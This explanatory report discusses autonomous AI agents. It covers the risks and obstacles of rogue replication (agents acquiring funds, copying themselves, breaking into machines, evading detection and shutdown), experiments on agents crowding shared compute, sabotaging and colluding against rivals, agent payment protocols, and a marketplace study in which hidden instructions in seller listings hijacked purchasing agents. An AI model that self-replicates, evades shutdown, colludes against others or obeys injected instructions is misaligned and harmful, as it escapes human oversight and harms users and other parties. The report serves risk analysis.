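
In 2024 METR analysed rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR argued that no decisive barrier would prevent this on a large scale. Even if that is right, serious obstacles could still make rogue replication unlikely at any particular time. The main replies to METR's argument concern funding, detection and hardware.

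The need for money is a strong constraint on agents that rent their machines. The illustrative agent with a surplus of $4.57 a day would need about 44 days to save the $200 reserve for one new copy. The population would shrink unless copies lasted longer than that on average. Theft or fraud could provide money much faster. An agent pays no rent on a hijacked machine, but the owner can disconnect it at any time.

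Agents that rent computing power also face identity checks. Allen and colleagues report that models can manage many parts of replication, such as setting up machines at a cloud provider, but struggle with identity verification and can't yet complete the whole process. An agent that breaks into machines avoids these checks, and Air and colleagues tested that route. This difference in route may partly explain why *Signals in the Noise* still judged, a month after their results came out, that agents couldn't yet replicate fully autonomously with public techniques. It also cites evidence from 2025, which is old for this field.

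An agent that copies itself leaves visible signs, but they are hard to tell apart from ordinary activity at companies that work with AI. The larger Qwen model's weights come to about 119 gigabytes, and an agent has to transfer them to every new machine and then run the GPU heavily. These companies routinely do both. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiments used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so defenders couldn't rely on a single pattern. METR found that AI companies could shut down a rogue deployment, but each company controlled the machines and could read the agents' reasoning. No single organisation would have that access to copies spread across many owners' machines, so the finding doesn't carry over easily.

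How much hardware an agent needs depends on the size of its model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open-weight models at around one terabyte, which would fill at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each unless the model were compressed. Two machines with eight H100s each would be enough, at about $1,050 a day if each GPU cost $2.74 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one older GPU, which rents for $24 to $48 a day. A small model can run on many more of the machines that an agent might reach, but it is less capable of breaking into them or earning money.

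Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to monitor. Barnett warns that even a small untracked share could involve many chips. Five leading developers were using 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. One thousandth of that is 6,100, which would be enough to run about 380 copies of a one-terabyte model or several thousand copies of a small one.

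Evidence from 2026 mainly weakens the reply that models lack the technical skill. Air and colleagues showed that several models could break into an easy target and install a working model, and developers have released more capable models since then. The July attack showed that agents could get into a real company's servers without being told to. Neither result shows whether an agent could find enough poorly protected GPU servers and keep them once defenders responded.

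If ordinary removal failed, the remaining options would be extreme. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer considered three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice against a rogue AI spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the use of specialised AI tools. The first two would also disrupt ordinary computers and communications, and no government would plausibly use them to remove a few hundred copies mining cryptocurrency.

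## What happens when many agents want the same limited resource?

AI agents that want the same computing power at the same time can overload part of it and leave the rest idle, even when none is hostile to the others. The outcome depends heavily on whether they make different choices.

Suppose 100 agents want to use a service that has room for 60, and none of them knows what the others will do. If each agent enters with probability 0.6, independently of the rest, the average number entering is 60. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9, so the number is usually between 55 and 65. If all the agents instead follow one shared random signal that tells them to enter 60% of the time, the average is still 60, but in each round either all 100 enter and overload the service, or none enters and it is idle.

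| How the agents decide | Average number entering | Standard deviation | Rounds with more than 60 | Average number served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with probability 0.6 | 60 | 4.9 | 46% | About 58 |
| Independently, with probability 0.5 | 50 | 5.0 | 2% | About 50 |
| All by one shared signal | 60 | 49 | 60% | 36 |

The last column applies to a service that turns away the excess and keeps working. If an overload would crash the service, the agents should enter less often. At an entry probability of 0.5, overloads almost disappear and the service still handles about 50 agents a round.

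Agents don't have to copy each other exactly to cause trouble. If every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ between their choices, then for N agents that each enter with probability p:

**Variance of the number entering = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]**

A correlation of 0 means the agents choose independently, and a correlation of 1 means they all make the same choice. With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the number choosing the resource from 4.9 to about 16.

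### Agents built on the same model

The economist Brian Arthur turned this kind of problem into a game in 1994. According to *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), he based it on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. People want to go, but not if the bar is crowded, and each person must decide without knowing what the others will do. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong. For example, if they all expect a quiet night, they all go, and the bar is crowded.

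Variety in agents' strategies can solve much of this problem. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reviews earlier work in which simple programs with different strategies kept attendance close to capacity without central control. When people played similar games, attendance tended to swing between too high and too low.

Organisations' systems and independent agents may make similar choices because they can depend on the same few families of models. Sharing a model doesn't automatically make agents' choices correlated, because a model's output is partly random. If each of 100 copies independently sought the resource with probability 0.6, about 60 would seek it. But if the model gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same information, copies with the same information will nearly all seek the resource or nearly all stay away.

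In a simple control test reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 16 agents running on GPT-6 Luna one job each to send to either of two simulated servers. The larger server could process six jobs a round and the smaller one two. In all 12 groups, when the agents could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten agents it rejected then all moved to the smaller server, which had been idle, and the eight agents rejected there all moved back. When the traffic figures were hidden, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

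### Finding spare capacity, using it and spreading out

The main experiment added an outage. The 16 agents had four rounds to finish their jobs. The larger server was down for the first two rounds and then recovered, but the status report ran two rounds late and still showed it as unavailable. To finish as many jobs as possible, the agents had to discover the recovery and divide their requests between the two servers.

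Agents rarely discovered that a server had recovered unless they had been told that it could. In controlled tests, Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the recovered server in none of 1,152 decisions when they had only the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules. Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that the server might recover. With a detailed status report that labelled its figures as delayed, Luna chose the recovered server 58% of the time and Haiku 99%. With a more compact report, each model chose it about 1% of the time.

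Acting on a discovery was easier than making one. Once agents knew that recovery was possible, seeing a record of one successful request raised the share that chose the recovered server by 68.5 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku.

Spreading out was the hardest part. At this stage nine agents remained, with one round to go:

**Jobs completed = min(requests to the larger server, 6) + min(requests to the smaller server, 2)**

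When nine agents share two servers, eight jobs finish if seven agents choose the larger server and two choose the smaller one, but only six finish if all nine choose the larger. Of five models tested, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always chose the larger server and completed between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88. Nine agents choosing independently, each with a 74% chance of picking the larger server, would average 7.40.

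The agents crowded onto the larger server because all nine had received the same prompt and nearly all gave the same answer, not because they were selfish. Each was instructed to complete its own job, and any one agent would have improved its chances by switching. An agent that joined eight others at the larger server had a six-in-nine chance of success, while the idle smaller server would certainly have accepted it. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were competing didn't fix the problem.

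Crowding wastes capacity only when time is short. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of waiting jobs to six, or allowed one more round, Haiku's agents still all chose the larger server but finished every job. An independent agent with no deadline could therefore tolerate much more crowding than a company system that has to answer a customer in seconds.

### When asking for too much pays

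In other settings, agents overload a resource because the rules reward it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share one simulated server. The agents provided image, text, video, code and voice services. The server could supply 20 units of computing power a round (each unit was a trillion calculations per second), and each agent could ask for between 2 and 8. If the total stayed within 20, every agent got what it asked for. If it went over, the server cut everyone's share:

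**Amount received = amount requested × (20 ÷ total requested)²**

If all five agents ask for 4 units of computing power, they each get 4. If one asks for 8 instead, the total requested rises to 24, and that agent gets about 5.6 units while the other four get about 2.8 each. If everyone asks for 8, they each get 2, and the server delivers only half of what it could. An agent that then returned to 4 while the others stayed at 8 would get only 1.2. An agent therefore gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do.

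Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, each for five rounds. Some agents had to put the quality of their own work first and avoiding cuts second, some had the reverse order, and some had both goals with no ranking. Each round, the agents also received a report on allocations and cuts. Agents that put their own work first wasted the most, but none of the instructions eliminated the cuts. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to reduce theirs.

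The result is plausible given the arithmetic, but the experiment had only three repetitions. The squared penalty is also unusually harsh. A server that divided its 20 units in proportion to the requests would still encourage agents to ask for too much, but it would not waste any computing power.

### Does sophistication help?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the outcome depends on one number, the ratio of capacity to population. In the experiments, seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran on small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which Johnson chose because they could run on devices such as cars or medical monitors.

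Each model predicted the next round's demand from the recent numbers, and outside code turned the prediction into a probability of entering. An agent scored a point if it entered when there was room or stayed away when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

In the simplest population, each agent decided by a coin flip, weighted so that the average number entering equalled the capacity. In more elaborate populations, agents used different models, adjusted their behaviour after wins and losses, or also formed groups with others of similar tendencies. The coin flips caused the fewest overloads when there was room for less than about half the agents, but with more room than that, the populations with both varied models and learning caused almost none. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

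Johnson attributes this to the agents sorting into opposing blocs, typically two groups of three plus a single agent. A bloc of three can by itself overload a resource with room for two, but it fits if there is room for four. Blocs can still be better than one large herd. At a capacity of two, letting agents form groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points compared with learning alone.

However, Johnson's experiments measured overloads, which a population of agents can avoid by leaving capacity unused. In the most elaborate population, an average of only three or four agents entered even when there was room for more. With a capacity of five, coin flips weighted so that five agents entered on average would overload the resource in about 36% of rounds. The elaborate population did better at high capacity partly because it left places empty. At a capacity of one, it overloaded the resource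 in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% for coin flips.

The coin flips also had an advantage because Johnson set them to exactly the right probability. Agents renting GPUs from a large cloud company would rarely know how many rivals they had or how much capacity was free.

Johnson reports that some agents won 84% of rounds at a capacity of one. The resource had room in only 8.5% of rounds, so these agents must have won mostly by staying away. An agent that needs computing power to finish a job would gain nothing from winning that way.

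Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with larger models. In 43 runs, three or four agents shared a resource with room for one or two, and the agents knew both the group size and the capacity. With four agents and room for two, a group of larger models including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by fair coin flips would overload it in 31.25% of rounds, because three or more agents choose to use it in five of the 16 possible combinations.

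This is weak evidence that more capable models share resources less well. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities they assigned to the agents, which had a very large effect. With three agents and room for one, groups told to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, while cautious groups did so in 25%, about the same as if each agent had decided by a suitably weighted coin flip.

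The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, at least three of the four agents entered each time, so the average agent took part in an overload at least 54% of the time. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members took part in an overload only about 21% of the time. The figures may come from different sets of runs.

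Ezaki and colleagues tested much newer models and found no simple relationship between capability and avoiding crowding. Sol and Opus, which used more reasoning, crowded onto one server just as Luna and Haiku did. But Sol made much better use of a simple remedy, a private random number, than Luna or Haiku did.

### Do agents turn on each other?

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents that spent "energy" on every token they produced, much as a self-funding agent would pay for its own computation. The agents ran on open-weight models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Writing 1,000 tokens used 30 units of energy with a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 with the largest model. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by correctly answering easy, medium or hard exam questions, and agents that answered the same question correctly split the reward. An agent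 that ran out of energy shut down unless another agent donated some.

Each version ran five times, for 30 rounds per run. In the competitive version, where each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, no agent donated any. The two largest models ran out of energy in every run, while the other three never did. When the goal was to maximise the group's energy, the smaller models gave energy to the larger ones to revive them, and some of the donors then ran out.

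One version allowed sabotage. An agent could use 10 units of energy and its turn to make a job worthless to anyone who tried it. Only one agent, running on Qwen3-8B, did this. It did so four times, always in the competitive version.

The low rate of sabotage is encouraging, but sabotage did very little for the agent that carried it out. The agent gave up a chance to earn energy and didn't receive the energy its rivals lost. Cryptocurrency miners that fight over hijacked servers have much more to gain from removing a rival. The result therefore doesn't show how agents would behave if shutting down a rival freed a GPU for them.

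The agents also showed subtler signs of self-interest. Before each round, they recommended actions to each other. In the competitive version, they were more likely to recommend that several others take the same job, which would split its reward. They also asked for donations that would have benefited only themselves.

Huang and colleagues found that agents could shut out a rival without sabotage. Three agents, A, B and C, queued for one GPU to run a six-hour job stage and then a four-hour one. They could afford both stages only during the first 20 hours, when GPU time was cheaper. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue while going to the back itself. In four of six trials, A used this option after its first stage, always for C, and C often moved A to the front in return. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheaper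 hours between them, and B never finished.

### Why the results differ

The studies use different rules, which explains most of the apparent disagreement.

| Study | Agents and resource | What an agent gained by holding back or going elsewhere | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezaki and colleagues | 16 agents, two servers | A better chance of finishing its job | Finished jobs |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 agents, one server | Nothing, and it received less computing power | Capacity lost to cuts |
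| Johnson | 7 agents, room for 1 to 6 | A point, if too many others entered | Overloads |
| Mori and Johnson | 3 or 4 agents, room for 1 or 2 | A point, if too many others entered | Overloads |
| Hansen and colleagues | 5 agents, 6 or 12 jobs a round | A reward it didn't have to split | Survival and energy earned |

Most of the studies report too much demand, while Ezaki and colleagues report unused capacity. Both can result from many agents making the same choice. A single server is overloaded if they all try to use it and idle if they all stay away. When there are two servers, the agents can overload one and leave the other idle in the same round.

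Scarcity also seems to matter less in Hansen and colleagues' experiment than in Johnson's. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs to six, the smaller models still survived every round of the competitive version. But with six jobs for five agents, the agents could all have avoided a clash, and a ratio of 1.2 isn't scarce by Johnson's definition.

The evidence on whether information helps agents avoid conflict also looks contradictory. Giving Ezaki and colleagues' agents traffic figures and the number of competitors did little to help them spread out. But Hansen and colleagues' competitive agents clashed over jobs less often with discussion than without it, 12.8 times per run compared with 21. Some of that drop occurred because discussion used energy and more agents shut down. The rest probably reflects what the agents told each other. A status report gives every agent the same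 information, whereas a recommendation can send one agent to the first job and another to the second. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used messages this way, to claim work on shared tools.

### Prices, quotas, queues and private randomness

Agents that crowd onto the same resource by accident only need a way to make different choices, but when agents gain by asking for too much, they need rules that remove that advantage.

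**Private randomness** is the simplest fix for accidental crowding. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number without telling it what the number was for. Average completions rose from 6.00 to 7.38 for Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 for Gemini. Sol's agents mostly chose according to whether their number was above a threshold. In one test, no agent with a number below 0.7 chose the smaller server, but two-thirds of those with a higher number did.

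The numbers had to differ within a group. When Ezaki and colleagues gave all nine Sol agents in a group the same number, average completions fell to 5.12. When they distributed the same set of numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one, the average was 7.25. The overall share of requests going to each server was almost identical in both cases, so the improvement came from how the agents' choices combined within each group.

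Haiku ignored the numbers and Luna barely responded to them, so some agents need an explicit rule. When Haiku was told to choose the smaller server if the number was below 0.22, completions rose to 7.33. The same rule reduced Luna's completions from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the agents that could still choose freely also chose the smaller server. Letting ordinary software make the random choice is safer. Programmers already do something similar when they add random delays, called jitter, so that failed requests aren't all retried at once.

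Randomness can't guarantee a perfect split, and it wouldn't help on Huang and colleagues' server, where an agent that randomly reduced its request would lose computing power to the others.

**Prices** can discourage greedy requests if the seller charges for each unit requested. If Huang and colleagues' server charged this way, an agent that raised its request from 4 to 8 would pay for four more units but receive only about 1.6 more. Each extra unit would cost more than two and a half times the normal price. Charging only for units received would remove that deterrent.

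*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) models a bar that changes its prices to manage demand, and suggests the approach could also apply to cloud computing. Prices work best when buyers value the resource differently. Suppose 100 agents run the same model, do the same kind of job and can each afford at most $3. At $2.99 they all buy, and at $3.01 none of them does. A price can therefore become another shared signal that the agents all respond to in the same way. An auction avoids this by breaking ties at random, although it still favours agents with more money.

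Quotas would directly stop the greedy requests on Huang and colleagues' server, because a limit of 4 units each would keep the total within 20. But if the text agent needed only 2 units and the video agent could use 8, equal quotas would leave some of the server idle. Quotas also depend on knowing who is asking. An independent agent with five accounts could collect five times the quota of a company with one verified account.

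**Queues** let a service handle excess requests without collapsing. In the opening example, if all 100 agents arrived, 60 would get in and the other 40 could go first in the next round. Nobody would need to predict anything, but the 40 would have to wait.

A fair queue can still give poor results. If the three agents queuing for Huang and colleagues' GPU had taken turns, their first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours. None could then have afforded the second stage, so no job would have finished. The alliance that shut out B at least completed two jobs. When Huang and colleagues charged $80 to move another agent forward, the alliance was temporary, but only A finished both stages.

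A central coordinator could do better than any of these by assigning seven jobs to one of Ezaki and colleagues' servers and two to the other. The researchers suggest this but didn't test it. An organisation could coordinate its own agents this way fairly easily, but independent agents would need a reason to trust the coordinator and follow its assignments.

### Organisations' systems and independent agents together

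None of these experiments put centrally managed agents and independent ones in the same competition, but the opening example suggests what might happen. Suppose an organisation runs 50 of the 100 agents and sends exactly 30 of them in each round, while the other 50 are independent and each enter with probability 0.6. The average number entering is still 60, but the standard deviation falls from 4.9 to about 3.5, so both sides benefit from the organisation's planning.

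If the independent agents all react to the same signal, the total is either 30, when only the organisation's agents use the resource, or 80, when all 50 independent agents join them. An organisation that predicted the 80 could hold back 20 of its own agents to prevent an overload. But then all the independent agents would get in, along with only ten of the organisation's, so the organisation would be giving up places to the agents that crowd in.

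An organisation can avoid this by reserving capacity, as large AI companies already do. If it reserves 50 of the 60 places, all its agents get in every time, and the 50 independent agents compete for the remaining ten. The overall ratio of capacity to population is 0.6, but for the independent agents it is only 0.2. Most of the congestion then falls on them, however well they coordinate.

These figures rest on simple assumptions, and the experiments can't settle how real agents would respond. In each experiment, all the agents operated under the same rules and couldn't rent from a different provider, open a second account or break into another machine. The studies give good reason to expect crowding among agents that receive the same information and have no way to divide the work. They don't show whether an organisation's coordinator would make room for outsiders or take advantage of their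 crowding.

Researchers could test this with a small change to Ezaki and colleagues' simulation. They could put eight of the 16 agents under a coordinator, let the other eight choose for themselves, and count how many jobs each half finishes. They could then repeat the test with some of the capacity reserved for the coordinated half.

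## What would lead organisations' systems and independent agents to trade?

Organisations' systems and independent agents have a reason to trade when each can buy something from the other more cheaply than it could produce it. This can happen even if one side is better at producing everything. But trade in routine work could easily end, because a firm that uses GPUs more productively than an agent does can rent more of them instead of buying the agent's output.

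### Gains from trade

Suppose a firm's system can use one GPU-hour to write 10 reports or do 20 data jobs, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet. An independent agent with a smaller model can write 2 reports or do 12 data jobs.

| | Reports per GPU-hour | Data jobs per GPU-hour | Reports given up for one data job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's system | 10 | 20 | 1/2 |
| Independent agent | 2 | 12 | 1/6 |

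The firm's system is better at both tasks, but the agent gives up fewer reports for each data job it does, so it has what economists call a comparative advantage in data jobs. Any price between a sixth and a half of a report per data job leaves both sides better off.

Suppose the firm and the agent agree to exchange each data job for a quarter of a report. The agent does 12 data jobs in an hour and receives 3 reports, whereas it could have written only 2 itself in that time. The firm gives up 3 reports, but its own system would have needed 36 minutes to do those jobs, and it can write 6 reports in that time.

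Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to specialise because, if a market rewards each agent for its contribution to a larger task, agents do best by concentrating on work where they have a comparative advantage.

### What happens when either side can rent the GPU

The example assumes that each side can use only its own GPU-hour. David Ricardo, the economist who made the argument famous, applied it to countries whose workers and capital mostly stayed within their borders. But GPU time can easily go to whoever pays most.

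Suppose reports sell for $10 and data jobs for $4. With an hour on a GPU, the firm can earn at most $100, by producing reports, and the agent at most $48, by doing data jobs. If a GPU rents for $60 an hour, the firm makes $40 and the agent would lose $12, so only the firm rents one. The agent can afford a GPU only when the rent falls below $48. If the firm needs data jobs done at the $60 rent, its own system can do them for $3 each in rent, while the agent would have to charge at least $5.

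If the agent owns a GPU that it could rent out for $60, it would earn more by doing so than by doing data jobs. It has a reason to keep working only if nobody will pay much for its GPU, perhaps because the GPU is old or has a poor internet connection. Each data job then means the agent gives up a sixth of a report, worth $1.67. If the firm can't find another GPU, as many buyers couldn't in early 2026, each data job it does itself means giving up half a report, worth $5, so a price of $4 per job would suit both.

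Skills or data that the firm lacks are a better basis for trade. If the agent had a useful data source that nobody else could access, customers might pay $6 a job. It would then earn $72 an hour, enough to cover the rent. This advantage may not last, though, because the firm could buy the data once and keep a copy.

### Buying a service or running another copy

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a seller, agree on a price and make a contract, and a company avoids much of this by directing its own employees. But larger companies are harder to manage, so in his view a company grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying it on the market.

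AI agents could reduce both kinds of cost. Software can find a seller and agree on a price in seconds, which makes buying easier. But an organisation can also start another copy of its own system in seconds, without recruiting or training anybody, and can let that copy read confidential files it wouldn't show a stranger. For routine work, the ease of adding copies seems likely to matter more than the ease of buying.

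Agents could make this choice separately for each part of a task. Tomašev and colleagues describe COALESCE, a proposed framework in which an agent divides up its work, compares the cost of doing each part itself with the cost of outsourcing it, and looks for outside agents with the right skills. If a buyer pays for every attempt and keeps trying until one passes, the comparison is roughly:

**Buy if (price + extra checking) ÷ share of jobs that pass < cost of doing the job inside**

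Suppose the independent agent charges $4 a job, checking a stranger's work costs the firm an extra 50 cents a job, and 90% of jobs pass. Each usable job then costs the firm $5. A firm with no spare GPU would also spend $5 to do the job itself, so it gains nothing by buying. If the firm pays only for jobs that pass, the cost falls to about $4.56 and buying is worthwhile again.

Buying also suits work that a firm needs only occasionally. If a new tool would cost $400 plus $3 a job to run, and buying the work from outside would cost $5 a job including checks, buying is cheaper for fewer than 200 jobs.

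Even then, the firm could buy from another company. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research that the card company funded, says that when an agent buys the wrong thing, it isn't clear whether the person who delegated the task, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant is responsible. Responsibility would be harder to assign with an independent seller, since there might be nobody behind it to sue. The seller would probably have to charge noticeably less than a company, or sell something that no company offers.

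Independent agents can buy from companies more easily than they can sell to them. They need inference, hosting and data, which companies already sell. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency. A seller takes little risk when the agent pays first. Early trade will therefore probably consist mostly of these purchases.

### How agents find, instruct and pay each other

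Companies have published several protocols (shared technical rules) for different parts of a transaction. In *The Agent Economy*, a blog post for the software company Splunk, Valentin argues that the payment protocols complement each other more than they compete.

| Protocol | What it does | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects an agent to tools and data | Anthropic, 2024 |
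| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Lets agents exchange requests and results | Google, 2025 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Records what a person has authorised an agent to buy | Google, with more than 60 other organisations, 2025 |
| x402 | Pays for a web request with a stablecoin | Coinbase, 2025 |

Suppose a company's research system needs a set of shipping prices. It could use a search tool through MCP to find an agent that sells them, then agree on the contents through A2A. AP2 would supply a signed record, called a mandate, showing that somebody at the company had authorised the purchase. An x402 payment would then work as follows:

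1. The buyer requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the web's old code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms.
3. The buyer signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in the dollar stablecoin USDC.
4. A third party, called a facilitator, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers the data.

With x402, the buyer doesn't need an account, a subscription or an access key, according to Stellar, a blockchain organisation. This suits an independent agent, which needs only a funded wallet to pay. AP2 suits an organisation's system better because it requires a signed mandate, and an independent agent may have nobody to sign one. The two can work together, since Google has built x402 into AP2.

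Agents can look for sellers in a catalogue that Coinbase runs, and Stellar reports that a December 2025 update added automatic discovery to x402. Paying without a person's involvement is harder. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that many purchases still stop at a wallet's approval step, where the time someone spends approving a purchase can be worth more than the purchase.

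The protocols also don't guarantee a good purchase. Valentin warns that an attacker can use hidden instructions to change an agent's decision before it signs, so a mandate can have a valid signature and still not match what anybody wanted. And if the data turns out to be useless, Visa says, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

### How much are agents really buying?

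*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 activity. A Turkish news report, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, explains that this is the number of payments, not of users or dollars. More than 87% were for 10 cents or less.

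Even counting the payments is hard, because the web request happens outside the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats its count as an upper bound that may include other authorised USDC transfers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts only transfers sent by 30 known facilitators. It reports 136.7 million payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each.

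The researchers then traced where the money came from and where it went. They classed payments as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if all the money stayed within a closed group of wallets. They classed payments as internal if the wallets showed strong signs of a link, such as an unusual shared source of funds, even if a little money left the group. For the remaining payments, they found no link between payer and recipient.

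| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| No link found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments, almost all to themselves, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, a funder put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. About 98% of the money the recipient received went back to the funder.

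Ling and colleagues explain why someone would inflate the number of transactions. Websites rank services by this number, some cryptocurrency tokens are promoted on it, and facilitators paid the network fees. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost only about $356,000 in fees. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, the daily number of payments had its largest sustained fall, though some of the biggest groups of wallets shut down at around the same time.

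Some internal payments may still reflect real business, since a company that manages wallets for many customers could fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for independent trade over 280 days, from the $187,861 ($671 a day) that demonstrably reached services in Coinbase's catalogue to the $20.3 million (about $72,000 a day) that they couldn't show to be fictitious. Even the upper total is less than Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX for half a day of computing power.

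Other estimates fall inside this range. Visa estimates that x402 handled $15.0 million across several blockchains from its launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026, excluding known test and artificial payments. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, gives $1.6 million for one 30-day period, compared with a reported $24 million. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, puts real volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day. All three draw on work by the same data company, Artemis, so their agreement provides less support than three independent estimates would.

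Some customers already exist. a16z crypto describes sales teams whose agents automatically pay for the details of potential buyers. Agents also buy computing power, current web data, programming tools and the output of other AI models, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*.

The trend is mixed. CryptoSlate reports that monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. Much of the earlier activity was speculation, according to *Who's actually paying?*, a study by TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, and payments for AI services picked up again in mid-2026. Among wallets that had paid on at least two days, Chainalysis found that 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, up from 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. It takes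 the refills as a sign of regular use, but somebody topping up a group of wallets to produce artificial payments would create the same pattern.

Very few sellers earn much. Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base, but only 811 different recipients among them. Of these, 624 had ever received an x402 payment and 249 had earned at least $10. The 624 had earned a median of $3.96 in total, enough to run the agent in the earlier $1-an-hour budget for about four hours.

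CoinTurk's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı* reports that the founder of t54.ai, a payments company, claims more than 10 million agent transactions on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain, mostly to pay for AI computing. On Base, another blockchain, Ling and colleagues found that only 0.9% of payments in a group of wallets linked to t54 went to anyone outside the group. That doesn't disprove the newer claim, but it is a good reason to wait for an independent count.

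None of these figures measures how much organisations' systems and independent agents trade with each other, because a blockchain doesn't record who directs a wallet. The timing of payments offers a clue. Wallets that paid for services in the catalogue were much busier at some times of day than others, while the fictitious and internal groups paid at a nearly constant rate. Genuine demand therefore seems to follow people's working hours, which suggests that much of it comes from tools that people or companies use. This is weak evidence, since an independent agent could also work to a schedule.

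Ling and colleagues found that the payments form separate clusters, each with many wallets paying one recipient and very little money flowing back. The payments therefore also don't look like a market in which agents buy from and sell to each other. But customers paying a company for a web service would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the payments are artificial.

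### What goes wrong in simulated marketplaces

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a marketplace where AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. Each simulated customer had an assistant that could search, send messages and pay. Agents for restaurants or building contractors answered questions and made offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

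The score for a purchase was its value to the customer minus the price. A $20 order, for example, was worth $40 if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise. Paying $18 for the right meal therefore scored $22, while paying $18 at a restaurant that lacked the parking the customer wanted scored minus $18.

Assistants using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total when they received the three best matches for each request. They did worse when they had to write their own searches, but still did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right food.

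More choice made the results worse. When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its results.

Assistants also tended to accept the first offer. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, so the fastest business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This would hurt an independent agent that saves money by using slow, discounted inference, because a company with reserved capacity could reply immediately and win the sale with a worse offer.

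Some sellers cheated with invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors and instructions hidden in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models to send every payment to the cheating business. An honest seller with no reputation would find it hard to compete for those customers.

These models are old, though dishonest sellers also fooled most of the newer models in Chen and colleagues' purchasing tests at least once. Bansal and colleagues' marketplace had no memory, so a cheating business couldn't lose its reputation, and every agent worked for a simulated person or business. The software is open source, so researchers could add independent sellers that have to pay for their own inference and leave the market when their money runs out.

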